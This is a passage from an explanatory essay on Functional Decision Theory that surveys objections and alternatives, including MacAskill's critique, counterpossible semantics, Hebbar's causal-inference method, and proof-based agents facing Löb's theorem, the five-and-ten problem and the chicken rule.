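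Newcomb's problem is easier for FDT if the predictor models the particular agent, including the shortcuts she takes. The prediction then depends on her own approximation, so she takes one box. If the predictor is only a good psychologist, the prediction may be no more closely connected to her decision than a near twin's choice would be.

A reader of the essay replied that people add logical nodes to a model for practical reasons, and that different agents may reasonably draw different nodes. An agent could use a single node for what she and her twin both conclude and treat their individual mistakes as noise. Her graph would then resemble the one for the 80% opponent, and she would cooperate. But she would still have to decide how similar two reasoners must be to share a node, and Levinstein and Soares have no theory of this.

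### MacAskill's objection

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doubts that there is any fact about which processes compute the same function. He first considers predictors who don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. One predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Another might paint the visible box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing she will find it hard to leave behind. Some version of Newcomb's problem arises whenever the predictor does better than chance. On the most natural reading, FDT treats the link between prediction and choice in these cases as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

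Demski replied in comments on the essay that it is not obvious one should take one box when the prediction methods are so weak. He also thinks there could be some dependence in the Scottish case. Suppose that a tenth of Scots, including the agent, take two boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children. If she supposes that she takes one box, she should perhaps suppose that the rest of that tenth do too. MacAskill responds to the idea of two-boxing in these cases that the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. That may be true of the evidential argument, but Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly base theirs on the predictor having modelled the agent's reasoning.

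MacAskill's more fundamental argument uses a calculator from a foreign country. It is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the two calculators compute different functions. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, both compute the same function. The argument then runs as follows:

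1. FDT lets another process vary with the agent's decision only if the process runs her algorithm or a suitably related one.
2. Which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs.
3. Nothing in the physical process makes one interpretation correct.
4. There is therefore no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm.
5. FDT therefore gives no definite advice, since she should take one box on some interpretations and both on others.

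The calculator example supports the second premise but doesn't establish the conclusion. The foreign calculator's display depends on the sum however we read its minus sign. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the display would be different. An FDT agent needs to know whether a process would behave differently if her output were different, and that doesn't depend on what the process's owner takes its symbols to mean. Similarly, an opponent who always does the opposite of what she does depends on her output as much as one who copies her.

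MacAskill expects related algorithms to raise the same difficulty, and he gives a better example. On most theories of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states. There are usually many mappings, so one process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's decision function under some mapping, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined choosing a different box. A defender of FDT could allow only simple mappings that someone could specify in advance and that would still work for other inputs. This would probably exclude the economy. But the defender would have to say how simple a mapping must be, and the mapping between a person's brain and a good model of her may be very complicated.

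Demski agrees that this is a big challenge, and that a satisfactory account should not imply that every process runs many algorithms at once. He replies that the graph may be subjective. Bayesians already accept that a decision problem does not dictate a unique set of probabilities, and the same may be true of logical dependencies. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. He also argues that others need facts about computation as much as FDT does. For instance, anyone who thinks that the mind is computational needs such facts to say whether an organism is suffering. He also argued that CDT must deal with logical counterfactuals because physics is mathematical, but later withdrew that argument.

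A subjective graph still needs constraints. An agent's probabilities must be consistent with each other, and she must revise them when she gets new evidence, but there are no agreed rules of this kind for logical arrows. Without them, two agents with the same evidence could draw different graphs for the 80% opponent without breaking a rule, although one would earn 1.6 on average and the other 1.4. Demski's point about the mind gives philosophers another reason to look for an account of computation, but it does not provide one. It gives no such reason to someone who rejects the computational view of the mind, and an evidential decision theorist can choose using correlations alone.

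MacAskill also finds it implausible that a small physical change could switch FDT's advice. If a process gradually became more like a predictor, FDT would at some point switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one. Demski replies that any theory based on expected utility has such thresholds, because a tiny change can make one option slightly better than another. This seems right, but it answers the objection only if the dependence can vary in strength, as it does with the match rate of 75%.

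One case in the critique assumes that the predictor simulated the agent. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. A note confirms that she predicted this. According to MacAskill, under FDT the agent should take the left box and burn to death, although she could live by paying $100.

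Equation (4) gives this result because setting the node to "left" reduces the chance of a bomb to 10⁻²⁴. Going left is then better unless dying is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski defends going left as the best policy given the probabilities before the agent saw the bomb. He compares the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet at excellent odds.

Another commenter pointed out that the recommendation depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb on the left, the predictor computed the agent's function on a different input. The node for seeing a bomb then has no arrow to the prediction, so an agent who does see one can go right. Even a perfect copy of the agent's algorithm therefore establishes the arrow only if it receives the same input.

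### Inferring the arrows from probabilities

*Operationalizing FDT* (Vivek Hebbar, March 2026) proposed a way to check a logical graph. Hebbar defines logical causation by *conditional independence*. Two facts are conditionally independent if, once certain other facts are given, learning one doesn't change an agent's beliefs about the other. Statisticians use the same relation to infer ordinary causal graphs.

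Hebbar explains the basic idea in a companion post, *A simple rule for causation* (2026). A person's laziness on a given day affects whether he carries an umbrella but is unrelated to rain. So carrying an umbrella can't cause rain, because if it did, laziness would be related to rain too. More generally, if anything is related to A but independent of B, then A is not upstream of B. If a long search finds no such thing, A probably is upstream of B. The rule can fail when a system cancels out an influence, as a good thermostat does with changes in room temperature. It can also fail when A has no measurable causes apart from those it shares with B.

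To apply this to mathematics, an agent needs joint probabilities for several logical facts. She has them while she is uncertain, but they become useless once she knows the answers. If she gives A probability 1, then P(A and B) = P(B) = P(A) × P(B), so A is independent of B whatever B is. Hebbar therefore needs a way for her to "forget" what she knows, and he considers three possible sources for the graph:

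- The agent could use her own model of the world, either by returning to an earlier state of it or by erasing some of the arguments she has learned. Hebbar has no specific method for this.
- She could use a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them over time. An earlier stage would serve as the state of ignorance.
- She could compare the lengths of arguments. Two claims are related if the shortest proof of both is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined, which happens when the proofs share steps. Hebbar would extend this to heuristic arguments, since people are often confident of a claim without a proof.

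An agent can compare arguments by proof length without forgetting anything, because learning a fact does not change the length of its proof. But a reader objected that this measure detects only claims that support each other. It misses claims that count against each other, because having a proof of one never makes the other harder to prove. The measure is also symmetric, so it can't by itself show the direction of an arrow between two claims.

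The agent also has to forget some of her observations when she intervenes. In an ordinary causal graph, she cannot yet have observed anything downstream of her act. In a logical graph she can, as Parfit's hitchhiker does when she sees that she has reached the city. Hebbar therefore distinguishes four versions of the do operation. The agent may first cut the links into her node, forget her observations of what lies downstream, do both, or do neither. In every version, she then conditions on her node having a given value.

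| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | Option 1: does not pay the driver | Option 2: pays the driver |
| Keep incoming links | Option 3 (EDT): does not pay the driver | Option 4: pays the driver |

Hebbar is undecided between options 2 and 4, which differ in a logical version of XOR blackmail, a case Levinstein and Soares use against EDT. In their version, an honest predictor sends an agent a letter only if either her house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites, which will cost her $1,000,000, and she will not pay. Paying would be evidence that the house has no termites but would not affect whether it does. In Hebbar's version, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no logical effect on whether she dies, yet she burns it under option 4,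 though not under option 2. Hebbar doubts that an agent who follows his theory could find such a proof without a real logical connection between the two events.

The same choice matters for the twins who approximate FDT differently. A slip that makes the agent more likely to defect is related to her output but not to her twin's. Hebbar's rule then implies that her output is not upstream of her twin's, so she defects under option 2, as the 2022 essay argued. Under option 4 she keeps the link from their common source, so her cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates too. She cooperates if the match is close enough, but she is then also an agent who burns the $10.

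Newcomb's problem is also affected. Suppose the predictor's rough model of the agent leaves out a quirk that influences her choice. The quirk is independent of the prediction, so her choice is not upstream of the prediction, and under option 2 she takes both boxes. This supports MacAskill's claim that FDT recommends one-boxing against far fewer predictors than it was meant to. The 80% opponent passes the test, because whatever influences the agent's output also influences the opponent's act.

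Hebbar does not claim that his method is complete. His agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks whether her probabilities have the independencies it implies, and revises the graph if they do not. He says that a proper formalisation would not need this guess. Several graphs can imply the same independencies but differ on what an intervention would change. Hebbar expects that real graphs have enough variables to rule out most false arrows, but he has not shown this for logical facts.

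Hebbar also has his agent never update on observations. Otherwise she could count her copies twice, once as evidence about her situation and again when she counts everything they do as a result of her choice. She may still update on logical arguments she works through herself. She therefore treats a sum she does in her head differently from the same sum on a calculator's display, a distinction he calls "arbitrary and ugly" but does not know how to avoid.

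## Supposing that a function returns what it does not return

An agent may know exactly which processes compute her decision function and still be unable to compare her options. To evaluate an option she will not take, she needs a counterpossible, which is a conditional with an impossible "if" clause. Philosophers have long argued about whether counterpossibles can be false, and FDT requires that some of them are. For example, if the function returned "both", the closed box would probably be empty, and FDT requires that it not be equally true that the box would be full.

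### Why the standard account gives no ranking

A *counterfactual* is a conditional that says what would be true if something else were true, such as "If it had rained, she would have taken the bus." In the accounts of Stalnaker (1968) and the philosopher David Lewis (1973), whether a counterfactual is true depends on *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, for Lewis, the sentence about the bus is true if she takes the bus in all the rainy worlds that are otherwise most like ours.

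An impossible "if" clause is true in no possible world. Any conclusion therefore holds in all of the closest worlds where the clause is true, because there are no such worlds. Philosophers call such conditionals *vacuously* true. *Counterpossibles*, Kocurek's survey of the debate, compares them to the claim that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants, which is true if the office has no zebras. Lewis accepted the result with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

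Williamson shows in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that the result doesn't depend on the details of Lewis's theory. Assume that the truth of "If A were so, B would be so" depends only on which worlds make A true and which of those also make B true. If A is impossible, both sets are empty whatever B is, so all conditionals that begin with A are true together or false together. One of them is "If A were so, A would be so", which is surely true, so they are all true.

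In Newcomb's problem, it would then be true that if the agent's function returned "both", the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz adds in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that the box would contain a round square.

This breaks the expected-utility formula, which weights each payoff by the probability that the action would lead to it. Suppose the agent accepts the standard account and is 90% confident that her function returns "one box". She must then be at least 90% confident that returning "both" would bring her $1,001,000, because that conditional is true whenever returning "both" is impossible. For the same reason, she must be at least 90% confident that it would bring her $1,000, and just as confident that it would bring her a billion dollars. These probabilities add up to far more than 1, and the billion alone adds at least $900 million to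 the supposed value of taking both boxes.

### Williamson's defence of vacuous truth

Most people would reject the claim that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. But the claim is true on the standard account, because squaring the circle is impossible. The example comes from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, who used such cases in 1997 to argue against that account.

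Williamson attributes the reaction to a mental shortcut. When two outcomes exclude each other, people assume that the same supposition can't lead to both. It seems obvious that the children would not have cared, so people reject the claim that they would have. The shortcut works for possible suppositions but fails for impossible ones. A similar habit makes "Every golden mountain is a valley" sound false, although logicians count it as true because there are no golden mountains. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) explains that a shortcut's false results feel as intuitive as its true ones, so philosophers who rely on intuition may be building theories on bad data.

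Kocurek finds the explanation incomplete. Many philosophers know that the circle can't be squared and accept that every golden mountain is a valley, yet they still judge some counterpossibles false. Even if Williamson is right about English, an FDT agent could use the shortcut as a tool, since her imagined scenarios needn't be true. She would still need rules for constructing them, and she could no longer get those rules from the meaning of "would".

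Another of Williamson's arguments raises a more specific problem. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, so whatever would happen if Hesperus exploded tonight would also happen if Phosphorus did. Normally, one can swap two names for the same thing inside a counterfactual without changing its truth. If a program returns "one box" on every input, and the agent's function also returns "one box", then "the agent's output" and "the program's output" refer to the same thing. Trivially, if the agent's output were "both", the agent's output would be "both". Replacing the second "the agent's output" with "the program's output" gives the conclusion that if the agent's output were "both", the program's output would be "both" too.

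A functional decision theorist can't accept this conclusion, because the program merely happens to agree with the agent. Kocurek would block the argument by allowing a swap only if the two names would still refer to the same thing under the supposition. But the agent can apply his test only if she already knows what else changes with her output.

### Which impossible world is nearest?

Nolan and his successors keep most of Lewis's theory but add *impossible worlds*. On their account, a counterpossible is true if its "then" clause holds in the closest worlds, possible or not, where its "if" clause holds. Few metaphysicians now object to such worlds, since one can treat them as sets of sentences, which can be inconsistent. In *Williamson on counterpossibles* (2017), Berto, French and colleagues defend the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false.

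Applying FDT requires knowing whether the predictor's copy also returns "both" in the closest world where the agent's function does. The impossible-worlds framework does not settle this, because a set of sentences need not contain everything that follows from it. Some impossible worlds therefore contain "the agent's function returns 'both'", "the predictor runs the same function" and "the predictor's copy returns 'one box'".

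Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed a measure of closeness in 2013. It ranks a world as closer when fewer of its sentences contradict the background facts held fixed in the conversation. Ties go to the world that preserves more of the inferences the speaker regards as evident without observation. Suppose the background facts include that the closed box is full. A world where the copy changes contradicts that fact, so the copy stays the same and the agent should take both boxes. If the contents of the box are not among the fixed facts, the two worlds may tie. The second rule then favours the world where the copy changes, because it preserves the inference from "same function" to "same output", and the agent should take one box. Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about whether to hold the contents fixed, so the measure supports each side's answer under that side's own assumption.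 Williamson also doubts that counting sentences can measure closeness at all when both worlds contain infinitely many.

Philosophers also dispute whether an impossible world can ever be closer than a possible one. Kocurek reports the philosopher David Vander Laan's example of a student's program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The conditional "if the program printed this, arithmetic would be consistent" seems false. Yet the program could print it in a possible world where the computer malfunctions. People who judge the conditional false are assuming that the computer works properly, even though a properly working computer could print this only in an impossible world.

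Newcomb's problem offers the same choice. If possible worlds always take priority over impossible ones, then supposing that the agent takes both boxes means supposing that her brain or hardware malfunctioned. The prediction stays the same, and two-boxing looks better. FDT avoids this by making its supposition about the function's output, which no malfunction can alter. All the relevant worlds are then impossible, so a rule that prioritizes possible worlds does not help to choose between them.

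One could require all copies of a function to agree in every world the agent considers, but this requirement would need its own defence, since Nolan argued that almost any principle of counterfactual reasoning fails for some impossible supposition. Adding it just to make FDT work would be much like drawing the arrow to the prediction by hand.

### FDT's defence

Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They give three reasons not to reject FDT because of this.

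Mathematicians easily reason about unproved claims such as the twin prime conjecture, but they do so without knowing whether those claims are false. Supposing a claim true while knowing that it is false is different, and English marks a similar difference. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is about what to believe if we are wrong about Oswald. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much more doubtful claim about how history would have gone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes, only the second kind of sentence still makes sense after the speaker has denied the "if" clause. One can say "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced", but not "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced."

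A number theorist wondering about twin primes can use the first kind of sentence, but an FDT agent who has worked out that she takes one box needs the second. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example for her case. They say we should expect elliptic curves, a family of equations, to have different properties if Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians know is true, were false.

Mathematicians reason from suppositions they know to be false, but usually to reach a contradiction. For example, if there were a largest prime, we could multiply all the primes together and add 1, and the result would have a prime factor not among them. As Schwarz observes, mathematicians accept whatever they can derive from such a supposition, including the contradiction. An FDT agent who reasoned this way could derive any conclusion about the closed box.

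An FDT agent has to stop drawing consequences from her supposition somewhere, and one of Williamson's examples shows how hard it is to say where. Someone answers "11" to the question "What is 5 + 7?" The claim that he would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13 sounds false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. So if he gave 0 right answers, he gave 1. Defenders of non-vacuous counterpossibles reply that the laws of arithmetic would have been different, so one can't keep subtracting as usual. In proofs by contradiction, they say, speakers do hold those laws fixed. Kocurek considers both sides' accounts of these proofs reasonable but unfinished. An FDT agent must let the consequences of her supposition reach the predictor's copy but stop them before 0 equals 1, and she can't learn how to do this from mathematicians' practice.

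The next part of the defence is that she needs only a narrow class of counterpossibles, those about how a predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm had a different output. Narrowing the class does not remove the difficulty. A program reaches its output through a series of steps. If the output were different, either some step would have gone differently or the last step would no longer have led to its usual result. The predictor may have relied on any of those steps.

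Computer scientists handle one narrow class of counterpossibles rigorously. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Nor can any algorithm decide which formulas of standard logic are valid, but one could if the stopping problem were decidable. Kocurek reports the philosopher Matthias Jenny's argument that the theory of such relationships depends on non-vacuous counterpossibles. *Against Vacuism* argues more generally that false counterpossibles in science are strong enough evidence to override the standard logic, and extends the point to mathematics. These examples count in favour of FDT's approach. But computer scientists know exactly what to change, because they give an algorithm the answers to one problem and leave everything else alone. FDT's dependency graph would specify what to change and what to leave alone, but nobody knows how to draw it in general.

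The defence ends with a comparison to CDT. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can perform only one act, yet she too imagines performing others. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any principled objection to an FDT agent "controlling" her function's output would count equally against a deterministic CDT agent controlling her act. This is a good reply to people who say that FDT agents are deluded about their powers.

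Under determinism, a causal agent who supposes a different act also contradicts the actual past and the laws of nature, but this does not show that the two theories are equally well defined. Logic permits worlds with a slightly different past or different laws, so Lewis's account can make some of the causal agent's conditionals true and others false. Even a causal agent who knows her own program can suppose that her hardware malfunctioned. An FDT agent has no such contingent fact to give up, because she supposes that the program returns something else when it runs correctly.

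### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his complaints. One is that an impossible supposition leaves the agent with incoherent probabilities. While she imagines that her function returns "both", she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that it does not. She is then certain of the axioms but not of what follows from them, which breaks the rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Joyce's representation theorem, and Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes that suppositions preserve coherence.

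This objection does not affect the arithmetic in the worked examples. Each example has a few variables, and intervening on one of them produces another valid probability distribution over the rest. But the examples work because they leave out the axioms that would refute the supposition. An agent with a richer model would have to decide which parts of mathematics to ignore, and the theorem provides no criterion for doing so.

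Schwarz also worries about how much the supposition covers. On his reading, an FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT in general recommended an act, and this supposition affects everyone who has ever followed the theory. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a causal agent, who would not have them.

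Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the father's choice belongs to a different node, because his beliefs and observations were presumably different. The son would then avoid misery, but the same standard would also assign near twins' choices to different nodes. Schwarz also asks whether FDT's recommendations in other problems stay fixed during the supposition. If they don't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

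He doesn't see why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which is true of some agents and false of others. Standard theories can handle that supposition, and a predictor who studied what kind of agent she is would have predicted accordingly. The proposal probably works less well for identical twins in separate rooms. If one twin had been a different kind of person, the other wouldn't necessarily have been, unless something made them alike.

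### Using a different function

Schwarz's suggestion resembles a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected. In that variant, the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function, rather than what would happen if her function *d* had a different output. She goes through a list of other functions, works out how well she would do with each, and imitates the best. Every function on the list keeps its true outputs.

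But the predictor examined *d*. If the agent imagines using a one-boxing function while the prediction about *d* stays the same, she loses the link between her choice and the prediction, which FDT was supposed to preserve. To restore it, she must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like the new function. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she is back to asking what would happen if *d* did something it does not do.

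In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong proposes a way to make the swap without contradiction. For each possible action, the method takes a function similar to the agent's that does return that action, and substitutes it into every process linked to her decision. In Newcomb's problem, it compares a world where both the agent and the predictor's model run a one-boxing function with a world where both run a two-boxing function. Both worlds are logically possible, so the method avoids supposing anything impossible. The dependence problem remains, because someone must still decide which processes receive the new function. Leong also leaves open what makes two functions similar enough.

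Sometimes what an agent knows is consistent with only one option. If a perfect predictor fills a transparent box only for one-boxers, an agent who sees a million dollars in it can infer that she will take one box. Leong has her erase what she knows about her choice, including her observation of the money. She can then compare one-boxers, who get $1,000,000, with two-boxers, who find the box empty and get $1,000. A causal decision theorist would object that erasing that observation settles the question in advance, and Leong gives no independent rule for what to erase.

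Erasing too much also causes problems. Suppose that someone will offer the agent a choice between $1,000 and $2,000 after she takes one box, or between nothing and $10 million after she takes both. If she forgets that she prefers more money, two-boxers may end up with $1,000 or with $10,001,000, and she can't say what two-boxing is worth. Leong's solution is to compare complete policies that cover all three choices. He describes the method as informal and thinks that if no erasure yields consistent alternatives, there was no decision problem.

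### Different source code, or no fact of the matter

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor considers a robot that reads its own source code, "A", and then performs action X. The robot later runs the code and confirms that A always outputs X in that situation, but it still wants to believe that it could have done Y. Taylor argues that no account of a world where A outputs Y could be fully worked out, because reasoning about it eventually leads to a contradiction.

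She prefers to say that if the robot had done Y, its source code would have been different, perhaps "B", and it would have read B instead of A. The programmers would have written a different program, so supposing a different action also means supposing a different past. This supposition is not contradictory, but an agent can no longer assume that its observations so far are independent of its next action.

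A commenter on the essay objected that consistent worlds may be badly misleading. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for $10 and going right for $5, and has learned from experience to go left. The most plausible world where her code makes her go right anyway may be very unlike ours, and going right there may pay $100. The commenter suspects that if a tenth of such worlds are unusually rich, she would keep going right about a tenth of the time, but admits that the argument is loose. Taylor replies that a world where a pure optimiser goes right for less money is stranger still. Taylor also expects her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, which is a serious drawback for anyone who adopted FDT because of the smoking lesion. If the lesion affected a person's source code, supposing that she refrains would mean supposing that her code is different and that she probably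 has no lesion.

Taylor's other proposal, which she held until shortly before writing the essay, is that there is no fact about what would have happened. An agent who has not yet decided doesn't know what she will do. She can look for conditionals of the form "either I don't take this action, or I get at least this much" and choose the action with the best guarantee. These conditionals don't require a world where her function returns something it does not return. But once she knows her action, every such conditional about the other actions becomes vacuously true, so two agents who know different amounts can disagree about whether she chose well. And if she becomes certain of her action before choosing it, she may have a guarantee of disaster for every alternative.

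## Choosing by proof, and how proofs can mislead

The guarantees that Taylor's agent looks for are ordinary logical claims, so an agent can try to prove them. Soares and Fallenstein build a decision procedure out of such proofs, and it needs no dependency graph.

### Searching for proofs instead of drawing arrows

In this setting, the environment is a program, E, which contains the agent's program, A, and computes the outcome. E's code determines everything that depends on the agent's output, including what any copies of the agent do. A proof that E returns a certain outcome if A returns "cooperate" therefore covers the copies' behavior, even if nobody has located them.

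The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One can encode a program and every step of its run as numbers, so PA can prove claims about what programs return. The procedure looks for proofs of sentences of the form

A() = *a* → E() = *o*

In words, if the agent returns action *a*, the environment returns outcome *o*. The arrow is the "if … then" of elementary logic, so the sentence is false only if the agent returns *a* and the outcome is something other than *o*. The procedure has four steps:

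1. Start with the best possible outcome.
2. Go through the available actions in order. If PA proves that an action implies this outcome, return that action and stop.
3. Otherwise, move to the next best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If no outcomes are left, return the alphabetically first action.

Soares and Fallenstein offer this as a way to formalise updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Like FDT, UDT has an agent choose the output of its algorithm instead of a physical act.

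They try the procedure on their prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, played by two identical programs. The procedure starts with the outcome 3, which only a lone defector gets. If the agent cooperates, its twin does too, and the agent gets 2. If the agent defects, the twin also defects, and the agent gets 1. So there is no proof that either action yields 3, and the procedure moves on to the outcome 2. PA proves that cooperating yields 2, so the agent cooperates, without needing to be told that its opponent is a copy.

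No computer could run this procedure as written, because there are infinitely many possible proofs to check and a search that finds nothing would never end. Soares and Fallenstein therefore assume a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search would ever stop. They think this is forgivable because they are trying to define the best action, not propose a practical method.

A more serious limitation is that the procedure can identify a good action only if PA proves which outcome the action leads to. Against an opponent who matches the agent 80% of the time, neither action guarantees a particular outcome, so no such proof exists. PA may also be too weak to settle the outcome when other agents are searching for proofs about what the agent will do.

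### A false "if" implies anything

The twin example works only if PA does not prove that the agent defects. If PA proved that, it would also prove that if the agent cooperates, it gets 3, because an implication with a false "if" clause is true whatever its "then" clause is.

Soares and Fallenstein show how the procedure can fail when it is used to find the best action for a program that always returns "Low". The actions "High", "Med" and "Low" lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that the program does not return "Med", so it also proves that if the program returns "Med", the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks "Med" before "High", it picks "Med" as the best action, although "Med" leads to 2. The same error can occur whenever PA proves that an agent won't take some action.

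This is the problem of vacuously true counterpossibles again, this time in arithmetic. Here it only makes an outsider's assessment unreliable, since the program returns "Low" whatever anyone proves. The problem is worse for an agent that acts on its proofs, because its actions can make a misleading proof possible.

### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The universe is a program, U, that returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. The agent has the source code of both programs. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

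[A() = 5 → U() = *x*] and [A() = 10 → U() = *y*]

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It seems obvious that the agent will find no such proof and will take the $10. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it takes the $5.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For some sentences, PA can prove "if PA proves this sentence, then the sentence is true". One might expect PA to be able to prove this about every sentence, but Löb showed that it can do so only for sentences that it proves anyway. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is:

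□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if one can prove that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then one can prove P.

Löb's theorem also shows why PA cannot prove its own consistency. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

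In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent eventually finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
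5. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true.
6. PA can prove step 5, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds this proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof *spurious*, although it contains no mistake. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since that gives the agent more time to find the proof.

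Demski and Garrabrant admit that they slightly cheated by having the agent take the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what each action yields and take the better action. Its choice would depend on the order in which it searched for proofs. If it looked at short proofs first, it would take the $10, because it is very easy to prove that taking the $10 yields 10.

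But spurious proofs can be short too. Suppose someone replaces the universe with a program that gives the same results through a long, complicated calculation. A genuine proof has to follow the calculation, which makes it longer, while a spurious proof can bypass it. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies the self-knowledge that misleads this kind of agent. The agent must know enough about its search to prove that it would find a spurious proof about the $10, if there were one, before it found a genuine one. It can't prove this about every action, because the same argument would then prove that it also takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

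No agent can be perfectly sure that its hardware works, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. An agent who is 95% certain of being in a five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't make the agent's expectations reasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it would be insane if it did so. If this is its only reason for going left, something is wrong with its reasoning.

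*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a similar example, in which an agent would take the best action only if a cosmic ray hit it. When the agent conditions on taking that action, it concludes that it should pay a large sum to have itself reset.

### The chicken rule

In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev reported a remedy for spurious proofs that Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov. Before looking for proofs about payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent won't take some action. If so, the agent immediately takes that action. This is the *chicken rule*, and an agent that follows it is "playing chicken with the universe".

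If PA proves only truths, the agent never has to act on the chicken rule. A proof that the agent won't take the $10 would make it take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, and the agent can't use one to show that the $10 is worthless. The argument in the five-and-ten problem fails at step 2, because if PA proved that the agent takes the $5, PA would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the chicken rule would make the agent take the $10.

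Soares and Fallenstein's procedure gets the same protection without an explicit chicken rule, by looking for the best outcome first. Suppose the procedure is choosing for itself, and PA proves that it won't take action *a*. PA then also proves that *a* implies the best outcome, because the "if" clause is false. The procedure must then return either *a* or another action that provably implies the best outcome. It can't return *a*, since PA would then have proved a falsehood, so it returns the other action, which does lead to the best outcome.

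If PA instead rules out none of the available actions, all the implications the procedure finds are genuine. In both cases, the procedure gets the best outcome that PA can prove attainable. The program that always returns "Low" has no such protection, because a proof about "Med" doesn't affect what it does.

Benson-Tilsen proves that nothing else works for a simple class of agents. Each agent has a halting oracle and a separate list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes down each list, records the first payoff that PA proves the action implies, and then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. For example, if the list for the $5 begins with 5 and the list for the $10 begins with 0, the agent takes the $5.

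The only search order that guarantees the best result begins every list with the highest possible payoff, or with an imaginary payoff above all the others. An agent that uses this order is in effect playing chicken, because if it could prove that it won't take an action, it would assign that action the highest payoff and would then have a strong reason to take it.

Benson-Tilsen still finds the chicken rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. In at least one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, an agent that takes any action it assigns probability zero may only ensure that every action has at least an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

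### Do short proofs show what would really happen?

The chicken rule ensures that an agent can suppose it takes each action without contradicting anything PA proves, but what follows from the supposition may still not be sensible.

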